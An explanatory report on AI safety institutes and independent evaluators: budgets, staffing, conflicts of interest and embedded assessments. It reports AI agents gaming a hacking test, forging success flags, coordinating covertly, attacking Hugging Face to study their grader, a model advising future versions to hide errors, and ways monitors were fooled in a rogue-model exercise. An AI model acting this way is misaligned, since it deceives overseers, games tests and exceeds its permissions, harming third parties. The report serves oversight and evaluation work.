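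These tools save the most time where a person can check the result quickly. An engineer can confirm a configuration mistake in minutes, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI system reading thousands of pages of an agent's records has missed something important. AISI's Transect, released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and then compare their interpretation with the original record.

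AI also can't take responsibility for deciding which risks are acceptable. AISI published its search for configuration mistakes three weeks before it discovered the July incident. A search for accidental errors would probably not have prevented the incident, because the agents' internet access was a deliberate choice.

### What can a small country leave out?

A small country doesn't need to repeat every test that AISI and CAISI run. It can usually leave out pre-release testing across many fields, large simulated networks, and chemical and biological weapons work, which requires scarce specialists and secure facilities. It also needs fewer engineers because it can use AISI's free evaluation toolkit, Inspect, as well as the additional research software that AISI released through the Engineering Playbook in June 2026.

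It still needs people who can judge whether a foreign result applies at home. A hospital network in Tallinn may differ from the one in a British simulation, and a model's safeguards may work less well in Estonian than in English. AISI's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI covers five languages, so most countries would have to run such tests in their own languages themselves.

About five people could probably run such an institute: two engineers, one of them responsible for security, a researcher who understands measurement, a policy adviser, and a coordinator to work with foreign institutes and borrow specialists from other agencies. This is a rough estimate. The team would need help to carry out the nine-person evaluation above, but it could repeat published tests on open models, run a few in the national language, and warn ministers when a headline overstates the evidence. With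 a smaller team, losing one engineer could stop the testing altogether.

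## How do institutes hire, pay and keep staff?

Institutes recruit from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies, which usually pay more. To compete, AISI got permission to fill some jobs without open competition and adds large allowances to ordinary civil service salaries. CAISI has much less money, and it lost its last permanent director in July 2026. Both need people who know frontier models well, and many of those people have worked for a developer or may want to later.

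### Budgets and headcounts

An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV on 30 November 2026 again put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, which would make AISI's roughly $80 million.

In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Its figure for CAISI, about $15 million, includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. AISI would then have a little under $90 million, so the two reports differ less than they appear to.

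Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that Congress attached to the 2026 spending law. NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI, so it could give the centre less than $10 million and still comply. The $55 million that some reports cite covers all of NIST's AI research, and NIST's own budget documents treat CAISI's money as part of the AI total.

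CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the number of companies it had testing agreements with grew from two to five.

| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About $80 million (from the ratio in WSOC-TV, November 2026) | About 200, over 100 of them technical (AI Security Institute, June 2026) |
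| CAISI | $10 million from Congress for 2026, plus about $5 million from the loan | Fewer than 70 (from the ratio in Transformer, July 2026) |
| All of NIST's AI work, including CAISI | $56 million for 2026 | 93 posts |

The last row comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

Other bodies are harder to compare. The EU AI Office hopes to recruit about 40 people in 2027, but that figure doesn't show how many work there now. The French and Singaporean institutes rely on existing organisations, so a separate budget figure for either would be less informative than AISI's.

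### What more money would buy CAISI

NIST asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. In June, NIST's budget office gave the requested total as $28 million (Gates and Szakal, in *NIST Budget Update*), apparently because it included an inflation adjustment.

The increase would fund 34 new permanent posts, including jobs for AI researchers, evaluation scientists, data scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million, a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, equipment and running costs.

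The average salary for these posts is about $146,000. Benefits bring the cost to roughly $200,000 per person, so CAISI's current $10 million would pay for about 50 such people and leave nothing for computing.

NIST said CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. Under the June order to stop publishing, more staff could still add to what the government knows privately, but Congress would have trouble checking whether it had got what it paid for.

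Some members of Congress want to spend much more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bill that would make CAISI permanent in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. He proposed raising the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. According to Transformer, House rules also prevented legislators from going above $20 million in that bill.

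### How AISI gets round ordinary recruitment

The British civil service must normally fill jobs through fair and open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when "the needs of the Civil Service" justify them. The ten kinds of exception include temporary appointments and secondments.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. AISI's parent department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

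The Commission responded with "class approvals". A department usually needs separate permission for each senior person it hires by exception. A class approval gave AISI permission for several appointments before it had chosen the people, provided that the jobs and the selection process met agreed conditions. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report its appointments. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments at first, raised the limit when it was satisfied with the reporting, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

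The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI appointed in this way, with notification dates from April to October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director, who might run a large part of a ministry. AISI's appointments included research and software engineers as well as a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The institute could therefore offer senior pay to specialists without making them managers.

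All 15 approvals last 24 months and will run out during 2027. AISI will lose these staff unless it finds another basis for keeping them. By then they will know the institute's tests and its contacts in other agencies, so they will be hard to replace.

The Commission and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, both call the scheme a success, but both helped to create it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers, but its source is the Commission's own article. AISI's size suggests that the scheme has worked, since it could hardly have hired more than 100 technical staff if most good candidates had refused. The Commission's article does not cover how many candidates did refuse or how long those who joined stay.

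Exceptions also don't speed up security vetting. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute told applicants for a security engineering job that they would need clearance and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. It considers people of any nationality, but a researcher who moved to the UK last year may not qualify.

American officials also think in terms of short stays. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI needs enough money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". NIST's budget request was for permanent posts. Staff can still leave these after two years, but the centre can also keep anyone who is good at the work and wants to stay.

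### What an engineer gives up

AISI pays most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top rate consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, which is about £21,600 a year at the top rate. If the allowance were included, the contribution would be about £42,000.

This is very high pay for the civil service. In February 2026 the department advertised a salary of up to £174,000 for a director general to run all its work on AI and emerging technology (Dunton 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). An AISI engineer on the top rate earns only £29,000 less than that maximum.

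CAISI probably pays less than AISI. NIST budgeted either $143,913 or $169,279 each for nearly all the specialist posts it requested. AISI's top salary is above the higher of these whenever a pound is worth more than about $1.17, as it usually is. But NIST's figures are for planning, and it may pay an individual more.

AI companies can offer more than either. Suppose a company would pay AISI's best-paid engineer a hypothetical £250,000 a year. Over a two-year appointment, the engineer would earn £210,000 less in salary at AISI. The institute's pension contributions would offset about £43,000 of that, leaving a loss of about £167,000 before tax. This assumes the company offers no pension contributions or shares. A growing company's shares can be worth more than the salary, so the real loss could be much larger.

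An institute has to make up the difference in other ways. AISI offers staff access to unreleased models from several companies, which no single developer can match. It also lets them publish and do research "without product pressure". CAISI can offer access too, but its staff have had fewer chances to publish since June 2026, and researchers rely on published work to get their next job.

### Cuts at NIST

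NIST cut the number of posts in its main research budget by about 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Over the same period, the work it expected from its staff rose slightly, from the equivalent of 2,218 full-time employees to 2,281. Many of the posts it cut were therefore probably empty, though some may have been empty only because people had left earlier in 2025.

The cuts did not reduce the number of AI posts at NIST, which rose from 81 to 93. But NIST had trouble using the posts and money it already had. In 2025, staff in the 81 posts did the work of only 67 full-time employees, and NIST committed $38 million of the $51 million that Congress had provided for AI that year.

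These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI may have filled its own posts faster. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a larger budget would quickly produce a larger team. A researcher with a company offer may not wait months for NIST to complete its paperwork.

### Changes at the top

CAISI had three heads in about four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post attributed the change to the White House realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

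Fall, an experienced manager of government science who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned on 20 July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called his departure "abrupt", but an official claimed afterwards that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Although that claim is convenient, it is plausible because NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had reportedly spent several weeks considering candidates for the permanent job.

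Raman became acting head while continuing to run NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The article also mentions staff departures, without giving a number.

It is hard to tell how much harm this has done. CAISI kept testing models, and the order to stop publishing came while Fall was still in charge, so his resignation cannot have caused it. Recruitment and influence are more likely to have suffered. Candidates cannot know who will be in charge in six months, and an acting head who also runs a large agency has little time to argue for the centre in the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer suggests that a law making CAISI permanent would help it attract staff. That seems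 right, but an administration could still change the centre's director every few months.

AISI's leadership has also changed, but with less disruption, and the institute kept publishing throughout. Its director, Ollie Ilott, became the department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His move may have helped AISI, because it left a former director overseeing AI policy in the institute's own department. The next month, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. AISI advertised both of its top jobs in June 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by September.

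### Staff who have worked for developers

AISI advertised for a Chief Research Officer with "a significant body of research work in frontier AI". Developers and a few universities and nonprofits do most of that research, so an institute that excluded former company staff would rule out many of the best candidates. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Someone with that background knows how companies train their models and which questions companies would prefer not to answer.

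Experience at an AI company may also weaken an evaluator's independence. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. Someone on a two-year appointment will soon need another job, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models they have been testing. They might soften a harsh finding without realizing it. AISI's temporary appointments help it recruit but make this problem worse.

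Staff can also be biased towards finding problems. A researcher who left a company in anger may be too quick to fault it, and one from a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risk may read an ambiguous result as dangerous. People who move between institutes and independent evaluators also tend to use the same methods, so they may miss the same mistakes.

The treatment of Burns did not reflect a consistent policy on directors' ties to AI developers. The White House reportedly objected to Anthropic in particular, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. A general rule against directors with ties to a developer would be a reasonable precaution, since a director negotiates with companies over access. Such a rule would also have disqualified Burns for his time at OpenAI, and the rule would have been known before he was hired.

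Companies can also influence an institute without hiring anyone. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. CAISI needs the money, and OpenAI's request may be sincere, but an institute that relies on a developer's lobbying for its budget has another reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

### Do the conflict-of-interest rules help?

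Institute staff are subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as other officials. In the US, it is generally a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects a company they own shares in or are negotiating with for a job. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission.

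AISI's staff work under the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. When officials leave for other jobs, UK rules let the government delay some moves or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues.

Both countries' rules deal fairly well with financial conflicts of interest. They indicate that an evaluator who owns a large stake in OpenAI should not decide whether OpenAI's model is dangerous. The rules are much weaker on career hopes and personal loyalties. American law covers an evaluator who is negotiating for a job at Anthropic, but not one who expects to apply there next year, and no rule can remove an evaluator's loyalty to friends at an AI company.

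Strict rules also make it harder for a small institute to use its staff's expertise. If a researcher from Google DeepMind joined on a two-year appointment and had to avoid Google's models for the first year, the institute could use their knowledge of those models for only half the appointment. It could assign them to other companies' models in the meantime, but those companies might object to someone who recently worked for a competitor seeing their secrets.

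Institutes can reduce the risk by fixing their scoring rules in advance, as AISI does, which leaves a sympathetic evaluator less room to adjust the result. They could also have someone with no ties to the developer check the most important judgements.

The Civil Service Commission could also publish more about the people appointed by exception to senior posts at AISI. Its table gives their names and job titles, but not their previous employers or the companies whose models they are barred from testing. Adding these would take little work and would let readers of AISI's reports judge for themselves whether a conflict mattered.

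## Who are the independent evaluators, and which tests suit them?

Most independent evaluators of frontier models are small nonprofits, and a few are firms or university groups. They are well suited to tests that need months of access to a developer's records and staff but no classified information, such as tests for deception. Governments should run the tests that need classified knowledge of weapons. Independent evaluators and governments can both test a model's hacking skills, and it helps if both do.

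### The main organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI agents could act on their own against their developers' wishes. Its best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to its website, METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others give it access to models and free tokens. Donors also support it.

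Apollo Research looks for "scheming", which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers to pursue unintended goals. Apollo also offers monitoring software called Watcher, which may bring in commercial income. Redwood Research, a donor-funded nonprofit, works on keeping AI systems under control even if their aims differ from ours.

Epoch AI mostly measures progress with benchmarks. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI disclosed the commission only after releasing the benchmark.

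Other evaluators are more specialised. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models for biological risks, and the security firm Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests their hacking abilities. Transluce examines how agents behave and whether developers' own tests would notice misbehaviour. Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside a model as it works. University groups usually publish tests that anyone can run. Princeton researchers, for example, led the work on SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix real software bugs.

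Developers have used several of these groups for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers such as METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidate. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers used their own methods, but OpenAI chose whom to invite.

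### Four checks of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent in another, so it is worth checking four things separately:

- **Money.** Does the evaluator rely on the developer for income, own its shares or do other business with it?
- **Questions.** Who decides what the evaluator investigates?
- **Access.** Can the evaluator get the evidence it needs, or only what the developer selects?
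- **Publication.** Can the evaluator publish an unwelcome finding without permission?

An evaluator that passes one check may fail another. A university group with no ties to a company can publish whatever it likes, but it may never get access to an unreleased model. The company may give full access to a consultancy it pays, but the consultancy may be unable to publish anything it learns.

Free tokens are a borderline case. An evaluator can't pay salaries with them, so they distort its judgement less than a fee would. But testing a frontier model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and a developer that supplies the computing can limit the research by supplying less.

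Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own the company's shares or depend on it financially. The list does not separately include freedom to choose the questions, although an evaluator with every other freedom could still spend months on a question the company can already answer.

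### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, after hiring advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written by two of its staff and Redwood's chief scientist. The three had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

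METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the last, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were. The investigators were therefore much better able to explain the agents' actions than to judge the company.

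The three spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 records of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in an early draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 records. METR estimates that these cover a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. If the visit had ended after the two days originally planned, the investigators would have relied on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had picked.

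According to the records, the attack on Hugging Face began with the test, ExploitGym, which told each agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. This is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could use a shared store of software packages to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two.

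Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could forge the flags that prove success. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject forged flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the forged flags would have passed.

The investigation's biggest weakness was its analysis. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, even though about 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. Its readings tended to reflect the point of view of the agents in the records. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR found no specific sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have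 noticed a lie.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

### METR's pilot with four developers

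METR had already tried a broader kind of assessment. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. An assessment tied to a model's launch can miss the most dangerous period, because a company may use the model internally for months before selling it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. xAI did not, though it has also given METR access to its models. METR negotiated the pilot's terms with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). It published the resulting Frontier Risk Report in May 2026.

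The central question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researchers divided this into three parts:

1. **Are the agents able to do it?** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth.
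2. **Would they try?** METR collected incidents from public reports, from the companies in private and from its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.
3. **Would the company stop them?** METR examined how well the companies monitored their agents.

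For the third part, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a rogue model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The leading models still have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors in the same way.

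METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits that warning, although it began in a test rather than everyday work.

Some of the reassurance depends on the companies' word. For example, they told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models to make their written reasoning look readable. If one of them had, the reasoning might be a poor guide to what the model was doing, and an outsider could hardly discover this without searching the training records. Still, the pilot gave METR evidence from four competitors about what their agents do at work, which a test of one finished model could not have provided.

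### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture was a weak choice on financial independence because Anthropic pays it directly and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

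METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of, for example, customer data and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction was unjustified, it can say so publicly. Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, though the scheme is voluntary and banks have to accept their examiners.

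In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and one of the three said that former colleagues were already afraid to.

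On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, is planned.
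- Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it is closer to technical help than to an independent check.

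Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, but it has agreed not to hide data because the data look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may also explain publicly what it could not examine. It can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

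| Arrangement | Questions | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Seven, by agreement | Records from OpenAI and interviews, over six days | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, redactions only in narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Less than METR has | Anthropic must approve |
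| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Four agreed claims about models | Agreed models, records and approved staff | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

Critics replied that OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. That is correct on the published terms, because an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's approval to discuss work with a colleague.

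OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators had some more general guidance in AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1.

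### Who should run which test?

Other dangerous industries have had to divide this work between governments and private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection systems, mostly American, which cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software and company accounts, among other things. It splits each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

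In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues found that governments do more of the work when the information is sensitive, a company's claims are expensive to verify, the risks are uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Governments also do more in industries with only a few large companies. Where the stakes are lower, efficiency matters more, so the job can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access.

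For AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially "white-box" tests, which use a model's inner workings, and "grey-box" tests, which use some of them. Private firms under public oversight could run "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and could audit companies' management and security. A large jurisdiction might then need hundreds of public employees. The study describes how industries divide inspections, but it doesn't measure which division prevents more accidents. Governments might inspect aircraft closely for historical reasons, so copying that arrangement would not necessarily make AI safer.

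The memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, adapts this framework to the question of who should design a test. An institute could design it alone or with contractors, fund outsiders to do it, or leave it to the AI company. The memo numbers eight criteria for choosing, four about the risk and four about the method, although its text refers to nine. It applies them to a classified weapons test but not to deception, so the last column below extends its reasoning.

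| Criterion | Test needing classified weapons knowledge | Test for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Government weapons scientists | Evaluators and developers |
| Sensitive information | State secrets | Mostly trade secrets |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | High, since agents already deceive people |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Strongest in public bodies | Weakened in a developer by its launch plans |
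| Access to the model | Extensive | Extensive, including training records |
| Cost | High | High, with months of staff time |
| Expertise in the method | Institutes can get round safeguards | Evaluators specialise in it |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard without a security clearance | Hard, because methods are new |

Thurnherr and colleagues use the criteria in two stages. They first rule out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. They then ask who among the rest would be quickest and who is independent enough for the size of the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test.

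### A test that needs classified knowledge

An institute might want to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The first stage rules out almost everyone outside government. Some private staff can get clearances, but private organisations find it difficult to run large projects with classified material and cannot access the most secret material. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should develop this test in-house, and Stein and colleagues' conditions lead to the same conclusion.

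Outside groups can still do some biological testing. Testing whether a model helps a novice find and use published information requires biologists and volunteers, but probably no secret information. The memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups to develop such tests, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some too. It gives the same advice for black-box hacking tests. If a government classified all biological testing, it would lose the help of specialists such as SecureBio and have fewer cleared scientists free for the tests that require clearance.

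### A test for deception

A test for deception is harder to allocate because the two frameworks can lead to different choices of evaluator. The test needs deep access, deals with a very uncertain risk and could reveal a danger to the public, so Stein and colleagues' conditions favour a government body. But it rarely needs state secrets, and much of the expertise is at Apollo, METR and Redwood, so the first stage of Thurnherr and colleagues' method would keep those groups as candidates.

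Outside groups that can stay at a company for months are better suited to this work. Models can recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators also need evidence from training and everyday use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks could arise inside the company long before a release. OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might never have seen those notes.

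Apollo's pilot is a practical example of such a test. The team will examine four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer. The team needs training data and records of what the model was rewarded for.
2. Determined testers cannot get the model to do it. The team needs several versions of the model and enough computing to try hard.
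3. The model has not tried to do it during internal use. The team needs monitoring records, and has to know which uses the monitors missed.
4. If the model did plan it, the plan would show in its reasoning. The team needs the full text of the reasoning, and experiments on whether a model can plan without writing the plan down.

A failure on the fourth claim would weaken the third, because a model that can hide its plans could have a clean record of internal use even if it had misbehaved.

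An institute should still take part. AISI's October replays of Mythos 5's behaviour showed that it has the skills. Stein and colleagues split the audit into steps, which suggests how to share the work. Apollo or METR could design the test and collect the evidence inside the company, and an institute could judge the evidence and repeat the most important experiments. Stationing the institute's own staff at every developer for months would take people away from the weapons tests that nobody else can run.

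### Goodwill and secrecy

Evaluators outside government depend on developers for continued access. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An organisation that needs its next contract will feel this pressure more than METR, which refuses fees.

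Publishing the terms helps because readers can then see which questions an evaluator was not allowed to ask. Having several evaluators at one company also helps, since a developer that stops working with one can't easily silence the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would mean that irritating a developer does an evaluator less harm. Public contracts or grants could reduce the dependence on company money, but evaluators would then have to please officials.

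Governments can suppress embarrassing results too. A minister who has promised to attract AI companies may not want to say that their best model is unsafe, and officials can call almost any finding about weapons or hacking a security matter. The June 2026 order to CAISI to stop publishing shows how easily a government can withhold results, although there is no evidence that it was hiding a particular one. AISI, by contrast, published its own embarrassing incident report in August.

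Independent evaluators are a safeguard against a government institute failing to publish what it finds. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrinks. It could also become one if its minister stops it from publishing. If METR finds that a developer's agents can escape the developer's controls, neither that minister nor a rival company can keep the finding secret.

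This safeguard doesn't work for classified weapons tests, because outsiders can't repeat them. If a government suppressed a bad result, perhaps only the developer would know, and the developer would have little reason to disclose it. An allied government's institute could repeat the test with its own cleared scientists, but it would need access to the model. AISI did not have that access when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

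## How do institutes and independent evaluators work together?

Institutes give independent evaluators free software, grants and contracts, and get tests, research and specialist knowledge in return. Most of these arrangements are between one institute and one partner. None of the arrangements specifies who should test a new model for which dangers in the weeks before its launch.

### Shared software

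AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, in April 2024, and anyone can use or change it for free. A test in Inspect has three parts:

- The *dataset* is the list of tasks, usually with a correct answer for each. In a hacking test, a task might be to find a password hidden on a server, and the answer is the password.
- The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. A simple solver sends the question once. A more elaborate one lets the model run commands, read the output and try again.
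- The *scorer* compares the model's answer with the correct one. It might look for an exact match, or have another AI model mark a written answer.

Testers can change one part of an evaluation and keep the others. They can run the same tasks on a new model, or switch from a simple solver to an elaborate one to see how much the model's performance improves. This also lets people cooperate without sharing everything. For example, a university group could write a better solver, and AISI could use it on tasks that the group never sees.

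AISI writes its own tests in Inspect, and METR switched from its own software to Inspect in January 2026. In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It later released software for isolating agents during a test, and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping agents under control.

Institutes also use tests built by outsiders. When AISI and CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they used METR's tasks, the biology test LAB-Bench and the hacking test Cybench. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had called for proposals for such tests a year earlier and paid for several, so private donors helped supply two governments with test material.

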